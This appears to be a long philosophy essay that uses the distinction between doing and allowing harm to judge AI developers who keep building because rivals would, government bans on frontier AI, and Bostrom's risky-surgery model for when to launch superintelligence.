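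Franz, Sassan and the dictator all mean to hurt people, but the same verdicts apply to agents who don't. Suppose a haulage firm agrees to drive a tanker of chlorine through a town on an icy night, knowing that another firm will take the job if it refuses. The tanker skids, and the gas kills ten people. The firm did the harm, even though nobody wanted the deaths and the other firm's tanker might have skidded too. If the firm had refused and the other firm's tanker had crashed, it would at most have allowed the deaths.

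### Victims who are no worse off

A rival that would go ahead anyway might still make a developer's harm easier to justify, even if the developer would be doing harm rather than allowing it. Woollard has claimed that harming is easier to justify when it makes the victim no worse off. Kamm's account of letting die supports a similar conclusion. She thinks a killing can share the features that make letting die more acceptable, for example, that the victim loses only life he would have had through the agent's help. She regards such killings as morally equivalent to letting die.

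A change to Rescue makes Woollard's claim plausible. Suppose a boulder is about to crush the man on the road whatever the driver does. Driving over him would kill him only a second sooner, and it would save five people. Many readers who would stop the jeep in the original story would probably let it go on in this one. Franz can't use the same defence, because no good comes of his torturing the victim himself. So Howard-Snyder can be right that Hans doesn't reduce Franz's guilt even if Woollard is right that some harms are easier to justify when the victim would have suffered them anyway.

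Unlike Franz, developers can point to benefits. But the people they put at risk are rarely doomed like the man under the boulder. A rival's system would be different and might hurt other people or nobody.

The defence also gives strange results when everyone uses it. If Franz and Hans could both plead that the victim was doomed, each would make the killing easier for the other to justify, although the victim would have lived if both had refused. Similarly, each of five developers might truthfully say that its own work left the public no worse off, even though the five together had left it much worse off. The defence seems safest when the background threat is natural, like the boulder, or comes from someone whom nobody could have persuaded to stop.

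### When a rival adds risk and when it replaces it

How much a developer lowers the total risk by stopping depends on whether its rival's risk adds to its own or replaces it. Suppose two developers each build a system with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so together they create a 19% risk. If one stops, the risk falls to 10%.

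The rival hardly weakens the case for stopping in this example. Stopping removes nine percentage points of risk, compared with ten if the developer had no rivals. The difference is the 1% chance that both systems would cause a disaster. If the developer's system causes a disaster, there is a one in ten chance that the rival's would have caused one too, so the claim that the harm was coming anyway would be false nine times out of ten.

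The excuse that a rival would have caused a disaster anyway is more often true when there are more rivals. If ten developers each have an independent 10% risk of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 65%, and one developer can lower it only to about 61% by stopping. If that developer's system causes a disaster, there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine would have caused one too. But each of the other nine can say the same, so this is another excuse that all ten can use.

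The risks from different developers may also be correlated. Companies train their systems in similar ways, so a flaw in the method might make all of the systems fail or none of them. If the risks are perfectly correlated, two developers that each create a 10% risk also create a 10% risk together, and neither can lower it by stopping alone. A developer that cites its rivals to justify continuing should therefore have some reason to think their systems would fail for the same reasons as its own.

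Now suppose that a careful leader can build a system with an 8% risk of disaster, and that doing so would win all the customers and make its rival give up. If the leader stops, the rival will build instead, with a 10% risk. The leader makes everyone safer by building, but if disaster follows, it will have caused the harm rather than merely allowed it.

A constraint against doing harm normally forbids this kind of trade, such as killing one person to stop someone else from killing two. On the illustrative scale, where harm done counts ten times as much as harm allowed, the leader's 8% risk counts 0.8 against building, and the rival's 10% risk counts 0.1 against stopping. Leaving other benefits aside, building would come out ahead only if the leader's own risk were below 1%.

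Insisting on the constraint would be odd, though, if exactly the same people faced either the 8% risk or the 10% risk. Quinn defends the constraint as a way of giving people a say over what happens to their own bodies. The man on the road would use his say to stop the jeep, but people who will face one of the two risks anyway would presumably choose the smaller. If they would, the constraint would protect the leader's record rather than the people in danger. The objection to building is much stronger if the leader's failure would hurt people whom the rival's failure would have spared, because those people would be in the same position as the man on the road.

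In practice, the leader has to be right about its rival. If both build, the total risk is 17.2%, rather than the 8% if only the leader builds. Stopping leaves a 10% risk, so building lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if the rival gives up and raises it by 7.2 if the rival doesn't. The leader therefore needs to be more than 78% sure that building will keep the rival out, which would be hard to claim when several companies already sell frontier models. The leader also has to be right that it is more careful than its rival, which may well have made the same calculation with the 8% and 10% reversed.

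### What developers promise and what they do

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to stop even if its rivals continued. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

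In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause dangerous AI development. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was among the critics. His *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the commitments he says the company abandoned, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

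Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advances, while the more careful ones could no longer study how to make it safe. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The company now promises to delay what it calls highly capable models in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it at least matches their precautions. If rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, it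 makes no promise to delay and says only that it would "strongly consider pausing". Anthropic has dropped its obligation to stop alone, though according to its log of changes it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate.

These promises may already matter. Anthropic's definition of a highly capable model depends on a threshold for automating AI research, which it would reach if, for example, AI doubled the pace of progress. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. But Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a document dated the day before says, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest model doesn't meet it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that models from July had crossed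 the threshold.

Anthropic's argument is better than the one Franz could have made. The company claims that stopping might leave everyone less safe, which is the kind of justification that Quinn's reading of the asymmetry requires. It doesn't claim that its rivals' continuing would turn the harm it does into harm it allows. But the company sets itself a lower standard than the two asymmetries require. It aims for the benefits of its models to outweigh the harms, whereas someone who accepts a constraint against doing harm would want them to outweigh the harms by a wide margin.

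Anthropic has held models back without waiting for its rivals to do the same. On 30 November 2026 it announced a six-week delay. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse, were not good enough. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model, and it said it might extend the delay in January.

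The delay weakens the claim that someone else would do the same harm anyway. Anthropic's rivals could release their own models in the meantime, but not the ones Anthropic was holding back. If those models would have been more useful to criminals than any rival's, Anthropic postponed a risk that no rival was ready to create.

But delaying the release of models is a much smaller step than halting their development. Amodei (2026), the essay in which Anthropic's chief executive announced the delay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Amodei also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he doesn't think that having rivals would justify building in every case. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's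 share filing as a sign that it would not slow the frontier on its own, and the six-week delay is consistent with that reading.

Amodei's main argument for building is that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top" in which others copy its safety methods, making the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist. If a leader with an 8% risk builds alongside one rival with a 10% risk, it must lower the rival's risk to about 2.2% to keep the total no higher than if it had stopped, which is a lot to expect from setting a good example. With four such rivals, it need only lower each one's risk from 10% to about 8.1%. The argument is therefore more plausible in a crowded industry than in a race between two companies.

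Even a leader that succeeded would be doing some harm to reduce the harm that others do, and the constraint against doing harm normally forbids that. An arms trader who sold to the dictator to gain influence over other arms traders would need very good evidence that he was influencing them.

### Models already released

Stopping doesn't undo earlier releases. If a model runs only on a developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, and leaving it on puts the developer in much the same position as the passenger on Quinn's train. But some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can then copy, run and alter the model, and the developer can't recall the copies. A developer that published a model in 2025 and stopped building in 2026 could still be the source of harm in 2030.

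The same pattern appears in a case called Poisoner. This morning a woman poisoned a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon. Unless she warns him now, he will drink the tea and die. Staying silent would not itself be killing him, because she would have killed him by what she did this morning. Philosophers call staying silent in such a case "letting oneself do harm".

Jason Hanna argues that letting oneself do harm is neither simply allowing harm nor simply doing it. Suppose a woman has poisoned someone's tea and has time either to warn her victim or to save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn her victim. But if keeping silent were simply allowing harm, she would be choosing between allowing one death and allowing five, and she should save the five. Now suppose five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them in time only by driving over someone who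 lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. It seems that she must not do this. But if keeping silent were simply doing harm, she would be choosing between killing one person and killing five, and she should drive on.

Ingmar Persson doubts that anyone can justify both verdicts. Defenders of the asymmetry have to give more weight to a person's own wrongs than to other people's to explain why she must warn her victim. Persson finds this self-indulgent, and asks why we shouldn't care about every violation of rights in proportion to how serious it is. They also have to give more weight to what she does now than to what she did this morning to explain why she must not drive on, and he sees no reason why the present should matter so much.

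Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change*, argues that cases in which an agent lets itself do harm are common whenever our actions affect later generations, because the harm takes so long to arrive that we have many chances to prevent it. A government that funds coal-fired power stations does harm, and if fifty years later it could avert the resulting warming but doesn't, it lets itself do harm. Its ministers will have changed, but it is still the same institution. An agent that had no part in the original decision and fails to avert the warming merely allows the harm. Similarly, a city council that refuses to replace the faulty railway switches it once bought cheaply lets itself do harm, whereas a pressure group that could have campaigned for new ones only allows it.

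Unruh treats letting oneself do harm as a way of allowing harm, but one that is harder to justify because of a special obligation. The poisoner wronged her victims by endangering them, so she owes them more than she owes strangers. She must therefore warn them before saving other people, but she may not kill someone on the way to warn them. The obligation also answers much of Persson's charge of self-indulgence, because the poisoner acts for the sake of the people she endangered rather than to protect her own moral record.

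Hanna had considered and rejected this explanation because it seems to leave out wrongs that have not happened yet. For example, a violent sleepwalker who has not yet wronged anybody ought to buy an expensive drug that stops her attacks, even if she could prevent more harm by giving the money away. Unruh replies that we also have obligations to people we can foresee wronging, as when someone prone to drunk driving orders a taxi before going out.

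If somebody mislabelled the jar and the poisoner put arsenic in the tea believing it was sugar, she was not at fault, but she should still hurry back when she finds out. A developer that published a model after running the best tests available at the time could therefore acquire obligations when it learns that the model is dangerous.

On this account, a developer that has published a dangerous model must do more than stop. It can't recall the weights, but it can warn the people most at risk, help other companies repair software the model can attack, and pay for defences. Suppose it can spend a fixed sum either on such work, which would save one life, or on malaria nets, which would save five. The comparison with the teapot suggests that it should protect the person its own model endangers. A rival that stopped on the same day but had never published such a model would be free to buy the nets.

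The comparison is less helpful when the harm depends on a malicious user. The person who drinks the tea doesn't know about the poison, whereas someone who downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital knows what he is doing. If his free choice means that the developer only allowed the attack, the developer has no earlier doing of harm to prevent, so Unruh's special obligation doesn't arise in the usual way. The obligation applies more clearly to harm that nobody intends, such as deaths that follow from a model's dangerous medical advice.

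The probability of harm also matters. Unruh thinks the poisoner may put her possible victims first even if she is only 75% sure the powder was arsenic. A developer will often have far less reason to expect harm from a particular model. If the chance of harm were 1%, letting five other people die to guard against it would be much harder to defend.

A developer might also argue that it must keep building to protect people from models it has already released. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously, and they could also be among the best defenses against a company's own old models. But someone who has poisoned others may not run over a person on a mountain path, even to save her victims. By the same reasoning, a developer may not seriously endanger people who were safe from its old model to rescue people the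 old model threatens. This objection does not apply if the new system endangers only the people it protects.

Once a developer has such a defence running, even switching it off is hard to classify as doing or allowing harm. In Hanna's Two Buttons case, someone started a process last week that is about to kill five people. Five minutes ago she pressed a button that will save them but kill somebody else. She can now press another button to cancel the rescue and spare that person. Hanna thinks defenders of the asymmetry would presumably say that she must cancel the rescue, because she should never have started it. Unruh suggests that they could equally say she must not, because the five are now safe and she would be putting them back in danger.

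A developer would face the same choice if its old public model threatened many people, and its new system protected them but endangered others. Shutting down the new system would let the old model harm people, while keeping it running would let the new system harm others. Unruh thinks the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm doesn't clearly support either choice, so the developer could not defend shutting down merely by saying that it had stopped.

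## A government forbids everyone to build

Unlike a developer that stops on its own, a government that orders a pause also stops people who would have carried on. Suppose one of them would have found a treatment for a disease that kills thousands of people a year. The disease would still cause the patients' deaths, but the government would have stopped someone who was going to help them. That is more than failing to help, and it may count as doing harm.

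### What a ban would cover

One of the most detailed proposals is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits anyone from using more than 10²⁴ operations (elementary calculations) to train a model. Training that takes between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval, and smaller projects would not. The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025.

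To enforce the limit, governments would track AI chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (a powerful Nvidia chip), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. People could keep using existing models, but the halt might last for decades, and the four researchers accept that it would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities. The limit applies to large projects regardless of their purpose, so it would also stop a large medical model.

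No government has adopted the treaty, but US advocacy groups are seeking something similar in court. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. An order against these five companies would cover much less than the treaty because every other developer could continue.

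Some states have asked for conditional bans. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and in October eight states sought an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. A conditional ban is easier to defend against the charge of blocking a cure, because a developer that meets the condition may continue. But if nobody knows how to meet the condition, the ban has the same practical effect as an unconditional one.

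### A form of murder

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die because the AI that would have saved them was not built is "a form of murder". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire, among other causes.

Taken literally, this would make an AI engineer who retires early and an investor who puts money into another industry murderers. Both slow AI down a little, but only by withholding their own work or money. The claim is much more plausible about people who stop others from building, and Andreessen may have had them in mind, since he writes of AI that was "prevented from existing". "Murder" is still too strong, because it normally implies an intention to kill, and supporters of a ban don't want any patients to die. But people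 can kill without intending to, so the weaker charge that a ban kills people might still be true.

Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. The first objection is weaker now, because both the treaty and the San Francisco suit would stop general-purpose models that scientists use. The second is important, but it concerns whether a ban would be justified. A justified ban could still count as killing, just as a driver who runs over one person to save five has still killed someone.

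How many deaths a ban must prevent depends on whether it does harm or only allows it. A government that lets developers build does not itself cause the deaths that follow, so on the illustrative 10-to-1 scale each of them counts 1 against it. If a ban kills the patients who go without a cure, each of their deaths counts 10, and the ban must prevent more than ten deaths for every one it causes. If it only allows their deaths, each counts 1, and the ban need only prevent more deaths than it allows. So the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm, which seemed to favour pausing, could favour letting developers build when a government forces the pause on them. Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate how many more patients would die under a pause.

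### Nets, respirators and donations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects a few cases that philosophers have used to test the idea of removing a barrier. In one version of Burning Building, a person trapped at the top of a tower jumps. A firefighter has put a self-standing net underneath and left to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy removes the net, and the jumper dies. In Impoverished Village, you have given your accountant full power of attorney and learn that, because of a misunderstanding, he is about to sign away 10% of your income to save people in a remote village. You phone and tell him not to. In Hospital, a doctor has just connected one patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it, and she disconnects the first patient to save them.

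The enemy seems to kill the jumper, while you and the doctor seem only to let people die. Yet all three of you act, and each takes away something that would have saved a life. Quinn and Bennett count every such case as doing harm. That fits the enemy's case but makes it hard to explain why cancelling your own donation seems so different. On their view, a ban also does harm, because passing and enforcing a law is an action.

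McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, tries to explain why the verdicts differ. On his account, you merely allow harm when you remove a protection that you provided yourself and that either needs more from you or has not yet started to work. Otherwise you do harm. In Impoverished Village you merely allow harm, because the money is yours and hasn't reached anyone. The doctor also merely allows harm, because the doctor provides the respirator and has to keep it running. The enemy does harm by taking away a net that somebody else put there.

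A government that bans private development seems to be in the enemy's position, because the cure would have come from a company. It makes no difference that the cure was not yet working. If the government had been funding the research and cancelled the grant, it would be in your position when you phone the accountant. McMahan's test therefore implies that a government might kill people by forbidding a private project but only let them die by cancelling a public one. This difference is no stranger than the one between cancelling your own donation and blocking the road to the bank so that your neighbour can't make his, though it will sound strange to the patients, who lose the same cure either way.

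McMahan also accepts that one person can act on another's behalf, or that several can act as a team, which is why it doesn't seem to matter if a second firefighter moves the first one's net to catch five people. A government might say that it acts for the whole public, including developers, but developers fighting the ban in court would be unlikely to agree that they are on the same team.

A more serious difficulty is that the test was made for protections that already exist. The enemy takes a net from under someone who is falling. A cure that nobody has invented is more like a net that nobody has designed. If the enemy had instead persuaded the city, ten years before the fire, to close a workshop that was trying to invent better nets, we would be much less inclined to say that he killed the jumper.

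The difference seems to be that no net was ever there for the jumper to use, so it is hard to say that he lost anything he had a claim to. The ten years can't explain the difference, since a bomb with a long timer still kills. Doubt about whether the workshop would have succeeded can't explain it either. If the enemy had taken away a worn net that had only a one in three chance of holding, and it would in fact have held, he would still have killed the jumper.

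### Whose cure it is

Woollard (2019) makes claims of this kind central in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, in keeping with her rule about barriers. Suppose a parked car would stop a boulder from crushing Victor, who is trapped on a slope, but Bob drives it away. On Woollard's rule, Bob does harm if the car was Victor's and merely allows harm if it was Bob's. If a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once, Woollard thinks he may take his own car but not Victor's.

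A ban is more like a third version, in which the car belongs to Carla, who is driving over to park it in front of Victor when Bob closes the road. Bob has wronged Carla if he had no good reason to stop her. But Victor's only claim to her car is that he needs it, and Woollard doesn't think need alone is enough. His claim would be much stronger if Carla had promised him the car or had already parked it there to shield him.

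By the same reasoning, a government that seized a medicine from patients' cupboards would be doing them harm. It would probably also be doing harm if it stopped a company from supplying a finished treatment the company had promised to trial participants. If it stopped a company from training a model that might one day help discover a treatment, it would probably be allowing harm to the patients, although it would be interfering with the company. Most people who would benefit from frontier AI are in the same position as these last patients, and people not yet born can't have been promised anything.

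Andreessen might reply that this gives ownership too much weight. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, while the rest goes to society. If that is right, most of the loss from a ban falls on people who own no part of what it stops. But the size of their loss doesn't show that they had a claim to what they lost, just as the villagers had no claim to your donation even though they would have received nearly all of its benefit.

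However, Woollard thinks that allowing harm through an action is harder to justify than allowing it by doing nothing. She also thinks that a new law can be part of the sequence leading to a harm, so legislators can't excuse themselves by saying that they only voted. If a law takes away something the victims had a claim to, the people who pass it do harm, just as someone who drives off in Victor's car does.

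### Between doing and allowing

Samuel Rickless thinks that anyone who removes a barrier to an existing threat merely allows harm. He thinks Burning Building looks like a killing only because the enemy is malicious. A passer-by who moved the net from under one person to save five would seem only to let the one die. On this view, a ban would also merely allow deaths from disease, because the disease is already a threat.

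But his example removes the malice and also adds five lives saved, so either change might explain the verdict. Suppose the passer-by has nothing against the jumper and takes the net to keep birds off his strawberries. He still seems to have killed someone. So the five lives probably matter more than the missing malice, and they may affect only whether moving the net is justified. A government could resemble either passer-by, since it might ban AI to prevent a catastrophe or to protect a domestic industry from competition.

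Matthew Hanser classifies such cases separately, as preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than letting them die, but is worse if the resources they need don't belong to the person who interferes. The chips and models that a ban would idle belong mainly to companies, so on Hanser's view a ban may be harder to justify than a failure to help. But he also holds that you prevent someone's rescue only if the rescue was already on its way. That might be true for a patient waiting for a treatment in its last trials, but the condition is hard to apply to someone born in 2080 whose cure depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

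Timothy Hall also proposes a third category, denials of resources. He thinks their moral status depends largely on who has a right to the resource, and that the rules about them don't come from rights people have independently of politics. This suits AI quite well, because who may use a vast amount of computing power, and for what, is partly a political question. It also means the dispute over a ban can't be settled by looking only at what happens between the government and the patient.

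Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call the middle category enabling harm. An enabler's action is relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process runs from it to the victim. If you push a cart into someone, your push reaches them through the cart, but if you remove a rock that would have stopped the cart, nothing travels from you to the victim. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it.

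In *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, Barry, Øverland and Matthew Lindauer tested whether ordinary people recognise the category. They ran three experiments in the United States, each with 240 users of an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Every participant read one of eight versions of a story in which a cart rolls down a hill and injures Tom. John pushes the cart, fails to put a rock in its way, removes a rock that would have stopped it, or puts down a rock that keeps Tom from getting out of the cart's path. In half of the versions, John knows that Tom will be hurt and could easily have behaved differently. In the other half, he couldn't have known.

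In the first experiment, participants had to choose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". When John knowingly pushed the cart, 83% chose doing, and when he knowingly failed to stop it, 90% chose allowing. When he removed the rock, 63% chose doing if he knew about Tom, but only 20% did if he couldn't have known. In the second experiment, participants could also choose "enabling harm". In the last, a new group rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

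| What John does | Chose "enabling" if he knew | Chose "enabling" if he couldn't know | Compensation if he knew | Compensation if he couldn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | 13% | 53% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| Fails to stop it | 20% | 17% | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Removes the rock | 37% | 63% | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Blocks Tom's escape | 53% | 77% | 6.0 | 2.6 |

Participants found "enabling" a natural description of the last two cases. But 53% also chose it when John unknowingly pushed the cart into Tom, which philosophers agree is doing harm. Some of them may have used the word just to blame John less. The answers about compensation don't support a middle category either. People judged a knowing enabler almost as harshly as someone who knowingly did harm, and an unknowing enabler about as leniently as someone who unknowingly allowed it.

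A ban is most like the case in which John blocks Tom's escape, since it keeps people from reaching something that would save them. The governments that signed the treaty would know they were giving up some benefits, so they couldn't plead ignorance as John could. But John would have lost nothing by leaving his rock where it was, whereas a government that doesn't impose a ban may expose its citizens to a catastrophe. The experiments didn't include a case in which John had a good reason to move the rock, so they don't show how people would judge him if he did.

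Someone who knowingly enables a harm may owe something to the people who lose out. A government that halted frontier AI for ten years could spend more on ordinary medical research in the meantime, or pay for existing treatments that some of its citizens can't afford. If it did neither, patients who lost out would have a much stronger complaint.

They would have a stronger complaint if they had been counting on the cure. Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues in *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?* that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it when people reasonably believe that an obstacle to the harm will stay in place, or that somebody will put one there. Suppose a health service closes its antibiotic laboratories because AI companies expect to do the work better, and the government then bans the AI. The ban leaves patients worse protected than if nobody had promised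 them anything. This is a reason to announce a pause early, before people come to rely on systems that may never arrive.

### Stopping a rescue that should not go ahead

These accounts all focus on the protection that a ban removes, and less on what that protection would have done to other people. Suppose a police officer blocks the jeep in Rescue before it can run over the man on the road, and the five drown. She has prevented their rescue, and she didn't provide the jeep, so McMahan's test seems to imply that she did them harm. But it would be absurd to accuse her of killing them, because any claim they had to be saved didn't include being saved by killing the man.

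If the road had been clear and she had stopped the jeep to check its papers, she would be seriously to blame. So whether a ban wrongs the patients depends on whether the developers could permissibly have gone ahead. If building frontier AI would wrongly endanger other people, banning it is like stopping the jeep to protect the man on the road. If building it would be safe, banning it is like stopping the jeep to check its papers, and Andreessen's accusation is exaggerated but not silly.

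The comparison works less well when the same people stand to gain and to lose. The man on the road and the five are different people, but many of the patients a new system might cure are also people it might kill. The comparison works better across generations, because someone who is eighty and ill may gain a good deal from faster development, while much of the risk falls on people born long after she dies.

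The officer also knows that the jeep will kill the man, whereas a government has to act on disputed estimates. If it overestimates the danger, it will have blocked a rescue that should have gone ahead. This is a reason to prefer a ban that the government can lift when the evidence improves. But the government does not have to be certain of the danger to impose one, since the officer should block the jeep even if the chance of the man dying were only 50%.

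### Whether the distinction applies to governments

The discussion so far has treated the government like an individual who blocks roads and moves nets. Some legal scholars think this is a mistake. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) argue that if executions deterred enough murders to save more lives than they took, a government that refused to execute murderers could not defend itself by saying it had only allowed the extra victims to die.

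Sunstein and Vermeule's reason is that government is "a special kind of moral agent". A private person can mind her own business, but a government is always choosing between policies for regulating other people's conduct, and leaving something legal is one of those policies. They therefore think the distinction between acts and omissions is misleading when applied to government. They add that people may overlook such trade-offs because they give too little weight to "statistical lives", the lives of people whom nobody can name in advance.

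If they are right, neither side in the dispute over AI can use the asymmetry between doing and allowing harm to argue for a government policy. Permission would not be better than a ban just because a ban blocks a cure while permission leaves the harm to developers. The government would only have to ask which policy would save more lives.

*Killing in Good Conscience*, a reply in the *New Criminal Law Review*, objects that the same logic would justify not only executions but also other injustices by the state, so long as they promised to reduce the total number of wrongs. Foot had already described a case of this kind. A judge can prevent a riot in which five innocent people will die, but only by framing and executing an innocent man. The judge acts with the state's power, and nearly everyone thinks he must not do it. This would be hard to explain if the distinction between doing and allowing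 harm did not apply to governments.

This seems a good reply about executions, where the state itself kills, but it is less effective when the argument is applied to AI. A government doesn't have to kill anybody to ban or permit frontier models, and either way it is deciding what other people may do. So Sunstein and Vermeule's argument that governments merely choose between policies is stronger for AI, which they didn't discuss, than for executions.

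A government is probably still bound by the constraint against doing harm, but it has much less of an excuse for harm it merely allows. Quinn and Woollard think the constraint protects people's bodies and belongings. If so, people need that protection from governments at least as much as from their neighbours. On Woollard's view, the permission to allow harm protects the agent's own body and belongings, but a government has no body or private life and holds its money for the public.

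Regulators who keep drugs off the market have long faced Andreessen's accusation. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017), defends a right of self-medication and argues that officials should not stop patients from using unapproved drugs. If a patient dies because an official kept her from buying a drug that would have saved her, the official has done more than fail to provide it, because he blocked a sale that both she and the seller wanted to make.

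Her argument is strongest when the drug exists and the patient alone bears the risk, and weaker when the risk falls on somebody else. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. The drug left thousands of babies with malformed limbs. The women took it willingly, but they did not know the danger, and their children had no say. Frontier AI is more like thalidomide in this respect than like an experimental cancer drug. A patient may accept a risk to her own life for a cure, but she can't accept it on behalf of everyone who will be born in the next century.

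The Trump administration has so far declined to pursue large-scale regulation because it fears falling behind China, Claims Journal reports. If a government permits building and a model then kills people, the developer will have done the harm and the government will have failed to prevent it. But a government has a duty to protect its citizens, much as parents do their children, so it can't say, as a passer-by might, that the danger was not its responsibility.

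A government does more than permit harm if it orders a dangerous system for its army or trains one in its own laboratories. It is then a source of the harm, along with the developer. Repealing a safety law is harder to classify. Under McMahan's test, repeal is like unplugging one's own respirator, which merely allows harm, because the government provided the protection and has to keep enforcing it. On Woollard's account, repeal looks more like driving away Victor's car, because the law was a barrier that a legitimate authority had put up to protect people.

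Woollard's answer seems better here. The doctor in Hospital unplugs her patient to save five others with the same machine, whereas a legislature that repeals a safety law may be saving nobody. The law also doesn't belong to the legislators in office. If they repeal it and people die as a result, they will have done those people harm, even if some of the dead were born after the vote.

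## Nick Bostrom's comparison of building with risky surgery

Pausing AI development could let people die of diseases that more capable AI would have cured, but building it could kill people if it ran out of control. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh these deaths against each other. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient with severe heart disease, who might die today from the surgery but has only months to live without it. He thinks this comparison is better than the one critics often make to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person gambles with a life that was not in danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects superintelligence, if it goes well, to cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

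### Forty years against fourteen hundred

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 years worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person would live another 40 years without superintelligence. He also assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone will stay as healthy as a 20-year-old. In rich countries, roughly 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. Someone who faced that risk every year could expect to live about 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, which he rounds to 1,400. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

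Let x be the probability of failure. Launching gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, and not launching gives them 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if 1 − x is greater than 40 ÷ 1,400, or 2.9%, so x must be below about 97%. Even if the launch had a 95% chance of killing everyone, the average would be 70 years.

This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the average person's remaining life to only 60 years, x would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

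Bostrom's general formula uses the yearly chance of dying before a launch, m₀, and after a successful one, m₁. It also gives weights, q₀ and q₁, to the quality of life before and after. Launching at once raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal weights, the limit is again 97%. If life after the launch were twice as good, this limit would rise to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%.

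A gamble isn't acceptable just because it raises life expectancy. Bostrom remarks that few people would toss a coin that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he told a critic that he never meant the simple model to show that a 97% risk was acceptable.

### How long to wait

In practice people can also launch later, after more research has made the system safer. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would lower it to 18%. But 1 person in 40 would die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so waiting would also reduce the average chance of survival by about 2 percentage points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

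The exact delay, t, comes from the formula

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the starting risk and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it (a fall of 10% a year makes r about 0.105). If the formula gives zero or less, launching immediately is best for people now alive.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
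|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 31 years |
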